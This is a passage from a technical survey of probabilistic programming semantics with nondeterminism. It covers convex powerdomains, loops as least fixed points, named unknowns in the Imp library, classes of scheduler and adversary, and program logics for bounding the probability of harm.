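Tix, Keimel and Plotkin, and also Goubault-Larrecq, matched these spaces with expectation functionals like those of the envelope theorem. The lower powerdomain corresponds to upper expectations, and the upper powerdomain to lower expectations. The convex powerdomain corresponds to compatible pairs of an upper and a lower expectation.

Without loops, one functional would be enough, because the upper expectation of f is minus the lower expectation of −f. This formula cannot be used for programs with loops, because an unfinished run counts as 0 and must rank lowest, so payoffs cannot be negative. In the table, the second and third programs have the same lower expectation for every permitted payoff but different upper expectations.

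To bound the probability of harm, a verifier needs the maximum over the nondeterministic choices, which the lower powerdomain keeps. This powerdomain is usually called "angelic", which is misleading here because the maximum comes from the choices most likely to cause harm. A run that causes harm and then continues forever contributes 0 to the probability, so the program should stop as soon as harm occurs.

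### Refinement as set inclusion

When programs denote sets of distributions, one program refines another if, for every input, its set lies inside the other's. If we replace one line of a program with a refinement of that line, the new program refines the old one, because there are fewer distributions to choose from when the lines are sequenced. Suppose engineers measure the signal and find that it delays the train on dry days with probability 0.05. They can replace `nflip() and flip(0.1)` with `flip(0.05)`. The probability of a delay now runs from 0.14 to 0.32, inside the earlier range of 0.10 to 0.34.

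This replacement counts as a refinement only because the sets are convex. Without convexity, the set for the original expression would contain the delay probabilities 0 and 0.1 but not 0.05. Convexity lets a developer implement a nondeterministic choice with a random one.

When programs may run forever, the comparison depends on the powerdomain. In the upper powerdomain, a program that might loop forever has the same meaning as one that certainly will. Every program refines a program with this meaning, because such a program guarantees nothing.

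### Loops as least fixed points

A loop is equivalent to a program that tests the condition and then either stops or runs the body once and then the same loop. The loop's meaning therefore appears on both sides of an equation, and is defined as the least solution in the order.

Suppose a machine repeats a job until it succeeds or breaks down. Before each attempt an operator chooses a setting.

| Setting | Job succeeds | Machine breaks down | Try again |
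|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Fast | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Let h be the largest probability that the machine eventually breaks down. It satisfies

h = max(0.01 + 0.49h, 0.05 + 0.05h).

We find the least solution by starting with h = 0, which describes a loop that never finishes, and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. This gives 0.05, then 0.0525, then 0.052625, and the limit is 1/19, or about 5.3%. Each number includes only the runs that finish within a certain number of attempts.

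The word "least" is needed for a loop that does nothing forever. Its equation is h = h, which every number solves, but the right value is 0 because the program never finishes.

Stopping the calculation early may give a number that is too low, so it can't be used as an upper bound on harm. A verifier can instead guess a bound and check it. If applying the right-hand side to a guess does not increase it, the guess is at least as large as the least solution. For a guess of 0.06, the careful setting gives 0.0394 and the fast one gives 0.053, so the probability of a breakdown is at most 6%. The corresponding check for lower bounds is unsound, because a guess of 1 would pass it for the loop that does nothing.

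### Choosing from infinitely many options

Repeated calculation from zero can fail to reach the least solution when a program chooses nondeterministically from infinitely many options. Körner, Bøving and Matheja (2026), in *Countable Nondeterminism in Weighted Programming with an Application to Mechanized Foundations*, give this example, where the adversary may pick any natural number:

```
while x > 0:
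    if x == 1:
        if flip(1/2): x = any natural number
        else:         x = 0
    else:
        x = x - 1
```

The program finishes with probability 1. However large a number the adversary picks, x eventually counts down to 1 again, and each time it does, the program has a new 50% chance of stopping.

We can compute the smallest probability of finishing by starting from zero and calculating in rounds. After n rounds, the result counts only runs that finish within n steps, so an adversary who picks a number larger than n makes everything after that pick count as zero. If the program starts at x = 1, the calculated probability is therefore at most 1/2 for every finite n, and the limit is also 1/2. Repeating the infinite calculation from that limit gives 3/4, and doing so once more gives 7/8. Reaching the true value of 1 takes an infinite sequence of these infinite calculations, a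 length written ω² in set theory.

A loop can still be defined as the least solution of its equation. Körner and colleagues prove that the least solution equals the minimal expected reward in every MDP, even with infinitely many actions. They checked the proof in the Lean proof assistant and believe it is the first machine-checked proof for arbitrary MDPs. Many soundness proofs for verification methods depend on this equality.

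The failure affects minima but not maxima. Two maxima can be taken in either order, so the largest probability of harm over all options and all numbers of rounds is still the limit of the ordinary calculation. The failure does affect an upper bound on harm obtained from the smallest probability of finishing safely. The calculated minimum is too low, which makes the bound too high but still valid.

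With infinitely many options, there may also be no best or worst one. If an adversary can pick any positive whole number n before the program runs `flip(1/n)`, it can make the probability of true arbitrarily close to 0 but never equal to 0. A closed set containing all these probabilities must still include 0.

### Randomisation that nobody wrote

Ong and Kozen (2026), in *A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism*, object that models of this kind often give the adversary extra power, such as letting it choose any mixture of the permitted distributions. For example, the program `nflip()` contains no random statement, but its convex meaning includes a fair coin.

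The extra power makes no difference to a bound on one probability or one expected value, because averaging cannot move a value outside the bounds. The objection is stronger when a claim involves several quantities at once. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (Verscht, Mertens and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that travels along a path with a time budget. Each move takes one unit of time. A fast move covers two places and causes a system failure with probability 0.3, while a slow move covers one place and does so with probability 0.05. For a distance of five places and a budget of five units, three plans without randomisation are optimal, meaning that improving one quantity would worsen the other.

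| Plan | Probability of reaching the goal | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|
| Fast move only at the end | 0.86 | 1.29 |
| Fast moves at the start and the end | 0.67 | 2.64 |
| Fast moves throughout | 0.49 | 2.81 |

Choosing the first plan with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6 achieves a probability of 0.74 together with 2.09 units of time left, which no single plan achieves. This mixture is useful if the designer controls the robot, but if the choices belong to an adversary who cannot randomise, convex closure adds a combination that can't occur. Claims about variance have the same problem, because an outcome that is certainly 0 or certainly 1 has zero variance, while an even mixture has a variance of 1/4.

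However, the randomness is often already available. In the three-line program with the overwritten coin, a scheduler that remembers the result of the coin flip can produce the even mixture without flipping its own coin, and a real attacker can toss a coin too. Varacca and Winskel prove that convex sets describe exactly what randomising schedulers can do, and they note that these schedulers can imitate ones with memory by flipping coins.

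If the adversary has no source of randomness, convex closure might cause a verifier to reject a safe system, but would not cause it to accept an unsafe one.

### Indexed valuations and multisets

Researchers who want to avoid convex closure have to drop one of the equations that lead to it. Varacca and Winskel drop x +p x = x. This equation doesn't carry over from individual elements to plain sets because x occurs twice on the left. Gautam proved in 1957 that an equation carries over only if each variable occurs at most once on each side.

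They replace the distribution with an indexed valuation, which lists the probability of each run separately even when several runs end in the same result. After the first two lines of the three-line program, the indexed valuation has two entries for false, each with probability 1/2, because two different runs end in false. The third line makes a separate choice for each entry, so both groupings give the same answer. A distributive law with plain sets then exists, and the semantics matches schedulers that do not randomise. But flipping a coin and ignoring it now changes a program's meaning, so a compiler that deletes unused coin flips would change the meaning too, even though every result keeps the same probability.

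Ong and Kozen instead replace sets with multisets, which record how many times each element occurs. They build on a distributive law between multisets and distributions discovered by Dash and Staton and, independently, by Jacobs. In their automata, a nondeterministic choice creates one copy of the process for each option, and the copies then make their random choices independently. The meaning of a program is a distribution over multisets of results. Ong and Kozen show that such distributions behave like polynomials, with nondeterministic choice as multiplication, and use this to decide whether two automata are equivalent.

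The method requires every cycle in an automaton to include a visible action, so that no process can multiply forever without doing anything. The equation x or x = x no longer holds, because two copies of x differ from one. Suppose both options are a fair coin that succeeds on heads. If z marks a success, the polynomial for one coin is ½ + ½z, and the polynomial for the choice is

(½ + ½z)² = ¼ + ½z + ¼z².

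At least one copy therefore succeeds with probability 3/4. Under the usual reading of nondeterministic choice, the program flips only one of the two coins, so it succeeds with probability 1/2 whichever coin it flips. Ong and Kozen intend their operator for choices that the programmer controls. If the environment makes a single unknown choice, the multiset figure of 3/4 is not the probability that the program succeeds.

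## Telling apart repeated uses of one unknown and separate unknowns

When a program uses an unknown twice, the modeller may mean one unknown or two. Suppose a drone flips a fair coin to choose between a north route and a south route around a hill. In an east wind it crashes with probability 0.02 on the north route and never on the south route, and a west wind reverses the risks. The wind direction is unknown. If both routes have the same wind, the drone takes the dangerous route half the time, so the probability of a crash is exactly 0.01. If each route has its own wind, both routes could be dangerous or neither, so the probability lies anywhere from 0 to 0.02.

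The `nflip()` in the earlier examples has no name, so only its position in the program distinguishes these cases. Relying on position conflicts with the ordinary rules for rearranging programs.

### One choice or two

In *Compositional Imprecise Probability*, Liell-Cock and Staton study the problem with two small programs that return red, green or blue. The shared program makes one nondeterministic choice and uses it in both branches:

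```
x = nflip()
z = flip(1/2)
colour = if z then (if x then "red" else "green")
         else      (if x then "red" else "blue")
```

The separate program makes another choice, y, for the `else` branch:

```
x = nflip()
y = nflip()
z = flip(1/2)
colour = if z then (if x then "red" else "green")
         else      (if y then "red" else "blue")
```

The separate program has four combinations of x and y. For example, if x is true and y is false, heads gives red and tails gives blue.

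| x | y | Probabilities of red, green, blue |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | (1, 0, 0) |
| true | false | (1/2, 0, 1/2) |
| false | true | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| false | false | (0, 1/2, 1/2) |

The separate program's credal set is the quadrilateral with these corners. The shared program allows only the top and bottom rows, where x and y agree, so its credal set is the diagonal joining those two corners.

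Both programs give the same bounds for every event. Red can have any probability from 0 to 1, and green and blue any probability from 0 to 1/2. Since there are only three colours, these bounds determine the bounds for all other events. The programs differ in how the probabilities of the colours vary together. Liell-Cock and Staton show this with a score of 10 for green, −10 for blue and 0 for red. The expected score is always 0 in the shared program, where green and blue are equally likely, but ranges from −5 to 5 in the separate one.

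The difference can affect the probability of an event when later code uses the colour. Suppose an alarm always sounds after green, never after blue, and with probability 1/2 after red. It then sounds with probability exactly 1/2 after the shared program, but with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 after the separate one.

### Deriving one program from the other

Programmers and compilers rely on a few laws when they rearrange code.

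- Reordering: two statements can swap places if neither uses the other's result.
- Discarding: removing a statement whose result the program never uses, or adding one, changes nothing.
- Hoisting: if both branches of an `if` begin with the same statement, it can move in front of the `if`, provided that the condition does not use its result. It can also move back.

Liell-Cock and Staton show that these laws turn the shared program into the separate one.

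1. Reorder the statements so that the coin flip comes before the choice of x.
2. Move the choice of x into both branches.
3. Rename x to y in the `else` branch. The name of a local variable makes no difference.
4. Add an unused choice to each branch, so that both branches begin by choosing x and then y.
5. Hoist both choices out of the `if`.
6. Reorder the statements so that both choices come before the coin flip.

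The trouble comes from the program after step 2:

```
z = flip(1/2)
if z:  x = nflip();  colour = if x then "red" else "green"
else:  x = nflip();  colour = if x then "red" else "blue"
```

The first two steps treat the two occurrences of `nflip()` as copies of one unknown, and the later steps treat them as different unknowns. So if all the laws hold, the shared and separate programs are equal. A semantics for unnamed choice must therefore either violate one of the laws or treat the two programs as equal.

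Reordering is not valid under the convex powerset monad. When the coin flip comes first, this monad allows a separate choice of distribution for heads and for tails, so x can be true after heads and false after tails. The program after step 1 already has the quadrilateral as its credal set, so the derivation fails at that step. Liell-Cock and Staton also describe a model in which reordering is valid but hoisting is not.

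Giving up the distinction has a worse consequence. In the notation of the convex semilattice equations, reordering a fair coin flip and a nondeterministic choice gives the equation

(s or t) +½ (u or v) = (s +½ u) or (t +½ v).

Suppose we also accept that the order of the options does not matter, so that "x or y" equals "y or x". Then

x or y = (x or y) +½ (x or y) = (x or y) +½ (y or x) = (x +½ y) or (y +½ x) = (x +½ y) or (x +½ y) = x +½ y.

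Every nondeterministic choice would be a fair coin flip, which would make the fair-coin fallacy a theorem. The convex powerset monad avoids this by dropping the reordering equation, as do indexed valuations and multisets.

### Naming the choices

Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by giving every nondeterministic choice a name, as in `nflip("a")`. A setting makes each name true or false, and a program's meaning is a function from settings to probability distributions. The shared program uses one name, so it has two settings, while the separate program uses two names and has four, which are the rows of the table above. A program's credal set consists of all mixtures of the distributions for its settings.

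All the laws now hold, because fixing a setting leaves an ordinary probabilistic program, which obeys them. After step 2 of the derivation, both branches contain `nflip("a")`. We can still rename the variable `x` to `y`, but the `else` branch still uses the name `a`. To reach the separate program, we would have to change `a` to `b` in that branch alone, which no law permits. The derivation of the fair coin fails for a similar reason. Swapping the options of a named choice also swaps the effects of its two settings, so we cannot swap them on only one side of a coin flip.

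Programs that were written separately may use the same name for unrelated unknowns, which causes a problem when they are combined. The model therefore attaches to each program the set of names it uses, called its grade. One program can follow another only if their grades have no name in common, and the combined program's grade is the union of the two. The two branches of an `if` may share names, because only one of them runs. A monad that tracks grades in this way is called a graded monad.

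If two grades clash, the programmer renames the choices in one of the programs. Replacing a name throughout a program with an unused one leaves the credal set unchanged. The theory also permits more general changes of grade, such as swapping true and false for one name throughout the program. These changes must keep every old setting reachable, since losing one could shrink the credal set.

### Tighter bounds

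Liell-Cock and Staton prove that when programs are sequenced with names, the credal set of the combined program always lies inside the set that the convex powerset monad produces from the credal sets of the parts. Sequencing with names therefore gives bounds at least as tight as the monad does.

The proof compares the number of ways to settle the choices. Suppose an earlier program has m possible results and a later one has k settings. With names, the later program has the same setting whatever the earlier result was, so there are k possibilities. The convex powerset monad allows a different setting after each result, so there are k^m. In the red, green and blue example, m and k are both 2, so there are 2 possibilities with names and 4 with the convex powerset monad.

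For the two coins whose chances of heads lie between 0.4 and 0.6, using separate names gives the bounds on the probability of a match under strong independence, 0.48 to 0.52. The convex powerset monad gives the wider bounds for epistemic irrelevance, 0.40 to 0.60. Similarly, the largest probability that the robot ends in the middle of the road is 0.48 with a name for each move and 0.60 with the monad.

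Tighter bounds are an improvement only if the unknown does not depend on the earlier outcome. If it can, the modeller should use a different name after each outcome. In the shared program, this means using a after heads and b after tails, which produces the quadrilateral again. The proof uses the same construction to recover the convex powerset result for any pair of programs.

### Why no further equations are possible

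A drawback of naming unknowns is that programs with the same credal set can have different meanings. For example, `nflip("a")` and `not nflip("a")` can both produce every distribution over true and false, but any setting that makes one true makes the other false. A simpler model might treat them as equal.

Liell-Cock and Staton prove in their second main theorem that adding any further equation between programs to their model would either break one of the laws or force two different credal sets to be equal.

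The two expressions produce different credal sets when each is placed in a program that flips a fair coin, then reports the expression's value on heads and the setting of `a` on tails. With `nflip("a")`, the reports "expression true" and "a true" always have equal probabilities, while with `not nflip("a")`, "expression false" and "a true" always have equal probabilities. A model that treated the expressions as interchangeable would therefore have to treat different credal sets as equal. The general proof applies the same test to any two programs that have different distributions under some setting.

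### Imp and duplicate names

Liell-Cock and Staton implemented the theory in Imp, a Haskell library of about 1,200 lines. Haskell's compiler checks the type of every expression before the program runs, and Imp includes the names of the unknowns in a program's type. The shared program has type `Imp '["a1"] Three`, and the separate program has type `Imp '["a1", "a2"] Three`, where `Three` is the type of the colours. Imp's command for nondeterministic choice is `knight`, named after the economist.

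The compiler rejects the following program with the message `Duplicate Knightian name: "a1"`:

```
twice = Imp.do
  y <- knight @"a1"
  z <- knight @"a1"
  Imp.return (y, z)
```

The error is deliberate because the repeated name is ambiguous. The programmer might want to use one result twice, or to get two results from a source with fixed but unknown odds, such as an urn with an unknown mixture of balls marked "true" and "false". A third model uses a separate urn for each draw.

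| Model | Probability that y and z differ |
|---|---|
| One draw, used twice | 0 |
| Two draws from one urn, replacing the ball in between | 0 to 1/2 |
| One draw from each of two urns | 0 to 1 |

An Imp programmer can express the top row by drawing once and reusing the variable, and the bottom row by using two names. The middle row is harder because each named choice stands for a fresh urn that the program draws from only once. One workaround is to use named choices to select a bias from a finite list, then flip two ordinary coins with that bias. If the bias can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, a verifier who tries only those endpoints will report too low an upper bound on the probability that the two flips differ, because each endpoint gives 0.32 but a bias of 0.5 gives 0.50.

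In Imp, the programmer resolves name clashes with the `tag` operation, which adds a prefix to every name in a piece of code. Liell-Cock and Staton decided against labelling repeated names automatically because the same name in two branches might receive different labels. That would turn the shared program into the separate one without warning.

They illustrate `tag` with a version of the robot that can also move backwards. A separate program, `robotDynamics`, describes a single move using two unknowns, "f" for the chance that the robot moves forwards and "b" for the chance that it moves backwards if it does not move forwards. Running the program twice without tags would cause a duplicate-name error. Tagging the runs "move1" and "move2" gives four separate unknowns, "move1.f", "move1.b", "move2.f" and "move2.b", with 16 settings in all. Whoever wrote `robotDynamics` does not need to know how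 often other programs will use it.

The types also show where imprecision can enter. If the list of names is empty, the program has a single distribution, and Imp's function for computing exact single probabilities accepts only such programs. But the answer may not depend on every name in the list. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host then opens another door that hides a goat and offers a switch. If the contestant's door hides the car, the host can open either of the others, and how he chooses is unknown. This unknown appears in the program's type, but switching wins with probability exactly 2/3 however the host chooses.

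### Drawing the unknowns as wires

A string diagram can show the same information. Its boxes stand for operations, and its wires carry values between them. If neither of two boxes feeds into the other, they have no order, so a proof needs no separate step to apply the reordering law.

In *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Sarkis and Zanasi (2025) add grading wires to string diagrams, which show a program's dependence on its grade separately from its ordinary inputs. They give axioms for a variant of Liell-Cock and Staton's model by combining two smaller sets of axioms, one for the grades and one for the underlying probabilistic operations. They represent programs with random choice, nondeterministic choice and conditioning as diagrams. They also use grading wires to represent interventions on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how random variables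 depend on one another.

### Loops and the modeller's decisions

Names work best when the modeller can list all the unknowns in advance. Imp can repeat a step, but the program's type must include the number of repetitions that introduce new unknowns. A loop that makes a new nondeterministic choice each round, with no limit on the number of rounds, would need infinitely many names. Liell-Cock and Staton leave such loops for future work because their theory covers only credal sets with finitely many corners, and a loop can produce a set with infinitely many corners. The theory also assumes finitely many outcomes.

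For some loops, a verifier can stop after a fixed number of rounds and count every unfinished run as harmful. The machine from the earlier example, whose operator chooses between a careful and a fast setting, tries again with probability at most 0.49. The probability that it is still running after ten attempts is at most 0.49^10, or about 0.08%. Ten names are therefore enough for an upper bound on the breakdown probability that is at most 0.08 percentage points too high, but they already have 1,024 combinations of settings.

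The compiler can detect a repeated name, but not whether two parts of the world share an unknown. For upper bounds on harm, using separate names is the safe default. Replacing one name with several keeps all the old settings, in which the new names agree, and adds others. The credal set can only grow, so the resulting upper bound also holds for the model with one name. Merging names removes settings, so the modeller needs a reason to believe that the unknowns are the same. For the drone, separate names for the wind on each route give a bound of 0.02. Evidence that both routes have the same wind would justify lowering it to 0.01.

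Liell-Cock and Staton suggest that their laws may be less relevant when a nondeterministic choice is a decision a designer has left open. A developer who fills in the details later can settle each occurrence differently and make the decision depend on earlier coin flips.

An unknown that can react to what happens needs a separate name for each situation it might see. Suppose the drone is in danger from an attacker with a radio jammer instead of from the wind. If the attacker sees which route the drone takes, he can jam that route every time. A single name would then give a bound that is too low, so the model needs a name for each route, even though there is only one attacker. If he sees ten coin flips before making one yes-or-no decision, the model needs 1,024 names, one for each sequence of flips.

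## What the adversary is allowed to see

The attacker with the radio jammer is more dangerous than the wind because he can see which route the drone takes. Two short programs isolate this effect. Both check whether an adversary's choice matches a fair coin flip, and they differ only in the order of their first two lines.

```
# Program 1                  # Program 2
guess = nflip()              coin  = flip(1/2)
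coin  = flip(1/2)            guess = nflip()
match = (guess == coin)      match = (guess == coin)
```

In Program 1 the adversary chooses before the flip, so the probability of a match is exactly 1/2 whatever it chooses. In Program 2 it chooses after the flip. If the adversary can see the coin, it can match it, choose the opposite, or do each some of the time, so the probability of a match can be anything from 0 to 1. If the coin is hidden, the probability is 1/2 again.

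The text of Program 2 does not specify whether the coin is hidden, so the semantics must. In the convex powerset monad, every earlier flip is visible. With a named choice, every flip is hidden, because the choice is fixed before the program runs. Gürtler and Kaminski let nondeterministic choices depend on earlier random outcomes, so the driver in their runway program can choose each speed after seeing how far the vehicle has travelled. If the driver had to fix all three speeds in advance, the largest probability that the vehicle is still on the runway would fall only slightly, from 3.61% to 3.55%.

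### Classes of scheduler

The most general scheduler takes the whole history of a run and returns an action, or probabilities for several actions. Analysts can restrict a scheduler's memory, its use of randomness and the information it receives.

| Scheduler | What its choices may depend on | An agent it could describe |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | the current state | a driver who reacts only to the road ahead |
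| Finite memory | the current state and one of finitely many internal modes | a machine controller of unknown make |
| Full history | everything it has observed so far | an attacker who keeps logs |
| Deterministic | no coin flips of its own | software with fixed but undocumented rules |
| Randomised | its own coin flips as well | a burglar who varies his routine |
| Full information | every variable, including secret ones | an intruder who can read the system's memory |
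| Partial information | the observable part of the state | someone watching a building from the street |
| Distributed | for each component, what that component can observe | accomplices who cannot talk to each other |
| Oblivious | how many choices came before | the weather, or a list of test inputs written in advance |

To define partial information exactly, the analyst specifies which states look alike to the scheduler. Two histories look alike if they have the same length and their states look alike at every step. The scheduler must act the same way after histories that look alike. If all states look alike, its choices can depend only on the number of steps taken. *Late Weak Bisimulation for Markov Automata* (2012) uses a version in which the scheduler can tell states apart only by the visible actions they offer.

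A distributed scheduler consists of a separate scheduler for each component. In *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*, Giro and D'Argenio illustrate it with one man who tosses a coin and another who guesses the result. A single scheduler that controls both men can make the guess correct with probability 1, even if the first man always hides the coin. If the guesser's scheduler can use only what he sees, the maximum probability of a correct guess is 1/2.

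The effect of restricting what an adversary sees depends on whether he can remember and randomise. Suppose a burglar walks down a corridor with two junctions that look the same, and has to go straight on at the first and turn at the second. If he has no memory and doesn't randomise, he does the same thing at both junctions and always fails. If he randomises, going straight on with probability q at each junction, he succeeds with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4. If he can remember whether he has already passed a junction, he succeeds every time.

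### When memory and randomness do not help

Suppose an MDP has finitely many states and actions, and the adversary sees the whole state. Then some memoryless deterministic scheduler achieves the maximum probability of ever reaching a given target, such as a crash. Giro and D'Argenio credit this result to Luca de Alfaro's 1997 thesis.

1. The possible futures from a state do not depend on how the run got there. Each state therefore has one value, the largest probability of reaching the target from it, whatever the history.
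2. The value of an action is the average value of the states it may lead to. Randomising between actions gives an average of their values, which can't exceed the best of them.
3. At each state the adversary can therefore pick one best action and always use it.

The last step has to break ties between equally good actions in favor of those that make progress towards the target. Suppose the adversary can press a button that causes a crash. Pressing it now and waiting one more step both have value 1, but an adversary who always waits never causes a crash.

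The theorem leaves only finitely many schedulers to consider, and linear programming finds the maximum in polynomial time without listing them.

The first step fails when there is a deadline, because the value of a state then also depends on the time left. Suppose a thief has two minutes to open a lock, and each attempt to pick or force it takes a minute. Picking succeeds with probability 0.4, and he can try again if it fails. Forcing succeeds with probability 0.5, but a failed attempt jams the lock permanently. His best plan is to pick first and force the lock if that fails, which succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. Always picking gives only 0.64, and no other memoryless scheduler does better, even with randomisation. Without a deadline, he could keep picking until he succeeded.

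The usual remedy is to add the remaining time to the state. This enlarges the model, but the theorem then holds again. A verifier who tried only memoryless schedulers on the original model would report a maximum of 0.64, which is too low.

Other questions can also require more than a memoryless deterministic scheduler. A scheduler may need memory when the question involves conditional probabilities, and players who move simultaneously may need to randomise. A scheduler may also need to randomise to satisfy a property that compares two of its runs. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives an example that requires one run to reach a marked state at its next step while another does not. A scheduler that picks each of two actions half the time makes this possible.

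### Why hidden states make the maximum uncomputable

An adversary who cannot see the state has to plan from a probability distribution over the states. There are infinitely many such distributions, and each may require a different plan.

The simplest model of this situation is a probabilistic finite automaton. It has finitely many states and reads a sequence of symbols, called a word. The current state and the next symbol determine the probabilities of the following state. An adversary who supplies the symbols without seeing the state is choosing a word in advance.

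Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, prove that no algorithm can always decide whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. In the underlying argument, the word encodes a computation and the automaton randomly checks it for errors. Finding a word with a high success probability then amounts to finding a computation that halts, which no algorithm can do in general. The result extends to partially observable MDPs, in which the planner receives incomplete or noisy information about the state.

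The maximum acceptance probability cannot be approximated either. Suppose we know that an automaton either accepts some word with probability above 0.9 or accepts no word with probability above 0.1. No algorithm can always tell which is the case. An estimate of the maximum with an error below 0.4 would settle it, so no algorithm can always provide one. Madani and colleagues state the approximation result for planning with undiscounted objectives. With discounting, later rewards count for less and less, so a planner can ignore everything beyond some distant step with little error.

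Giro and D'Argenio extend the result to distributed schedulers. They build a system with two components. One stores the automaton's state and updates it at random. The other chooses the symbols and can read only those symbols, so without randomisation its scheduler is a word.

The proof also requires showing that randomising would not help. For any time limit, the probability of reaching the target is an average over the moves a component might make after a given local history, so always making the best of those moves is at least as good as randomising. Only finitely many local histories fit within the limit, so the randomness can be removed from them one at a time. Since the limit can be as long as we like, the maximum over distributed schedulers equals the maximum over words.

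A verifier can still easily compute the maximum under full information, which is a valid upper bound on harm but may be far too high. With a fixed deadline, there are only finitely many deterministic plans, so an algorithm can try them all, although their number grows exponentially.

Restricting the adversary to memoryless partial-information schedulers can make the computed maximum probability too low. Giro and D'Argenio note that de Alfaro's algorithm for partial information computes the maximum over this smaller class. In the example of the burglar and the two junctions, that maximum is 1/4, but a burglar with memory succeeds every time.

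Minimum probabilities are easier to approximate. *An algorithmic approximation of the infimum reachability probability for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (Giro, 2010) gives an algorithm for approximating the smallest probability of reaching a goal when the adversary cannot see the state. The algorithm tries all words of length r and takes the smallest probability of reaching the goal within r steps. This gives a lower bound that approaches the true minimum as r grows. For an upper bound, the algorithm tries words that end by repeating a block of symbols forever. To avoid the goal with certainty from some point on, an adversary needs to know only which states are possible, not how likely they are. An automaton with k states has at most 2^k sets of possible states, so blocks of at most that length are enough.

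This helps bound the probability of harm if every run is certain to end in either harm or safety, whatever the environment does. The largest probability of harm is then one minus the smallest probability of safety. Giro's algorithm never overestimates the probability of safety, so the resulting bound on harm is valid whenever the algorithm stops.

### Schedulers that read secrets

Many security protocols use random choices to hide information. Suppose a coin flip decides whether Ann or Ben sends a tip-off to a journalist. The other sends a dummy message, and encryption makes the two messages look the same. An eavesdropper who sees only the order in which they arrive should have a 1/2 chance of identifying the source. But in the standard model the scheduler determines the order, and its choice can depend on the result of the coin flip. It can deliver the tip-off first every time, and an eavesdropper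 who knows that it does so identifies the source with probability 1.

*Probabilistic Anonymity and Admissible Schedulers* (2007) shows that a protocol known to be anonymous is no longer anonymous if the analyst allows every scheduler, so it requires anonymity only under "admissible" schedulers. In *Hiding sensitive information from the scheduler*, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi also find that a scheduler with full knowledge of the state can leak a random outcome by basing its decisions on that outcome. They build the scheduler's restrictions into the syntax of the model. *Epistemic Strategies and Games on Concurrent Processes* replaces the scheduler with two interacting players, which relates these restrictions to what each agent knows.

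*Task-Structured Probabilistic I/O Automata* (Canetti, Cheung and colleagues, 2013) presents another solution, the task-structured probabilistic automaton, which groups actions into tasks. For example, "Ann sends her message" is the same task whatever the message contains. The scheduler fixes a sequence of tasks in advance, and each component carries out its task with whatever data it has, so the order of the messages can't depend on the coin.

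A fixed sequence cannot react to public events either, so it may leave out some behavior of real networks. Canetti and colleagues add local schedulers, which make choices inside a component using only that component's information. They apply the method to oblivious transfer, in which a receiver obtains one of a sender's messages without revealing which one. According to *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), a survey of Nancy Lynch's work, the model grew out of difficulties in composing automata that make both random and nondeterministic choices.

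### Adaptive and oblivious adversaries

Researchers who study algorithms usually compare two extreme kinds of adversary, both of which know the algorithm. An adaptive adversary sees random outcomes as they occur, while an oblivious one has to fix all its choices in advance.

*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between adaptive and oblivious adversaries with a computer that has two pages of data but room for only one in its cache. In each round the adversary requests a page. If that page isn't in the cache, the computer counts a miss and picks at random which page to keep. An adaptive adversary can always request the missing page and so cause a miss in every round. An oblivious adversary can cause a miss in all n rounds with probability only 1/2^n, which is about 0.1% for ten rounds.

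Even so, an oblivious adversary can do better than chance by using its knowledge of the algorithm. If it alternates between the two pages, every hit is followed by a miss, because the cache still holds the page just requested. After a miss, the chance of another is 1/2. In the long run, two rounds out of three are misses.

The type of adversary can also determine how fast an algorithm runs. In randomised consensus, n processes share memory and must agree on a value, while the adversary decides which process takes the next step. One method is a vote in which each process repeatedly adds a random +1 or −1. An adaptive adversary can stop a process that has drawn an unwelcome vote but has not yet recorded it. It can hold back one vote per process, so the result is secure only if the margin is larger than about n. It takes about n² random votes to produce such a margin.

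Hagit Attiya and Keren Censor proved in 2008 that against an adaptive adversary, the best possible expected total across n processes is of order n² steps. Against an oblivious adversary, James Aspnes gave an algorithm in 2012 in which each process takes of order log log n steps in expectation. With 65,536 processes and constant factors ignored, each process takes an average of 65,536 steps against the adaptive adversary and 4 against the oblivious one.

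### Two logics for the two adversaries

A program logic is a set of rules for proving that if a program starts in a state satisfying one condition, it ends in a state satisfying another. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues, 2024) gives such a logic for adaptive adversaries. The final condition has to hold for every distribution the adversary can produce.

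Write A & B if the adversary decides between outcomes A and B, and A ⊕ B if a fair coin decides. In Program 1 the proof considers each guess separately. Whether the guess is true or false, the coin flip gives match ⊕ mismatch. The combined result is

(match ⊕ mismatch) & (match ⊕ mismatch),

which simplifies to match ⊕ mismatch, so the adversary is right exactly half the time. In Program 2 the proof gives only match & mismatch, which holds for any distribution and so guarantees nothing.

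Simplifying A & A to A is invalid for some conditions A. Suppose A is "x is certainly 0 or x is certainly 1". If the adversary chooses x = 0 half the time and x = 1 half the time, each option satisfies A, but the mixture does not. Zilberstein and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving "or" and "there exists" out of their conditions on distributions.

The logic for oblivious adversaries represents the adversary as an infinite tape of choices, written before the program starts. Each nondeterministic choice reads the next entry. In Program 2, the guess is the first entry on the tape regardless of how the coin lands, so the probability of a match is 1/2 for every tape.

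However, a hidden coin can affect how much of the tape the program reads. Chen and colleagues give an example equivalent to this one:

```
x = flip(1/2)
if not x: y = nflip()
z = nflip()
```

Suppose the tape begins with true, false. If x is true, the program skips the second line and z takes the first entry, true. If x is false, y takes the first entry and z takes the second, false. So z always equals x, even though whoever wrote the tape never saw the coin. A named choice for z would avoid this, because its setting would be the same whether x is true or false.

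Chen and colleagues handle the leak by tracking the position on the tape. They call a random value private if it is independent of that position, and leaked if it may not be. If x is a private fair coin when the program reads the next entry, the proof that z matches x with probability 1/2 has three steps.

1. The tape is fixed, so its position completely determines the next entry, z.
2. The position is independent of x, and anything determined by the position alone is therefore independent of x too. So z is independent of x.
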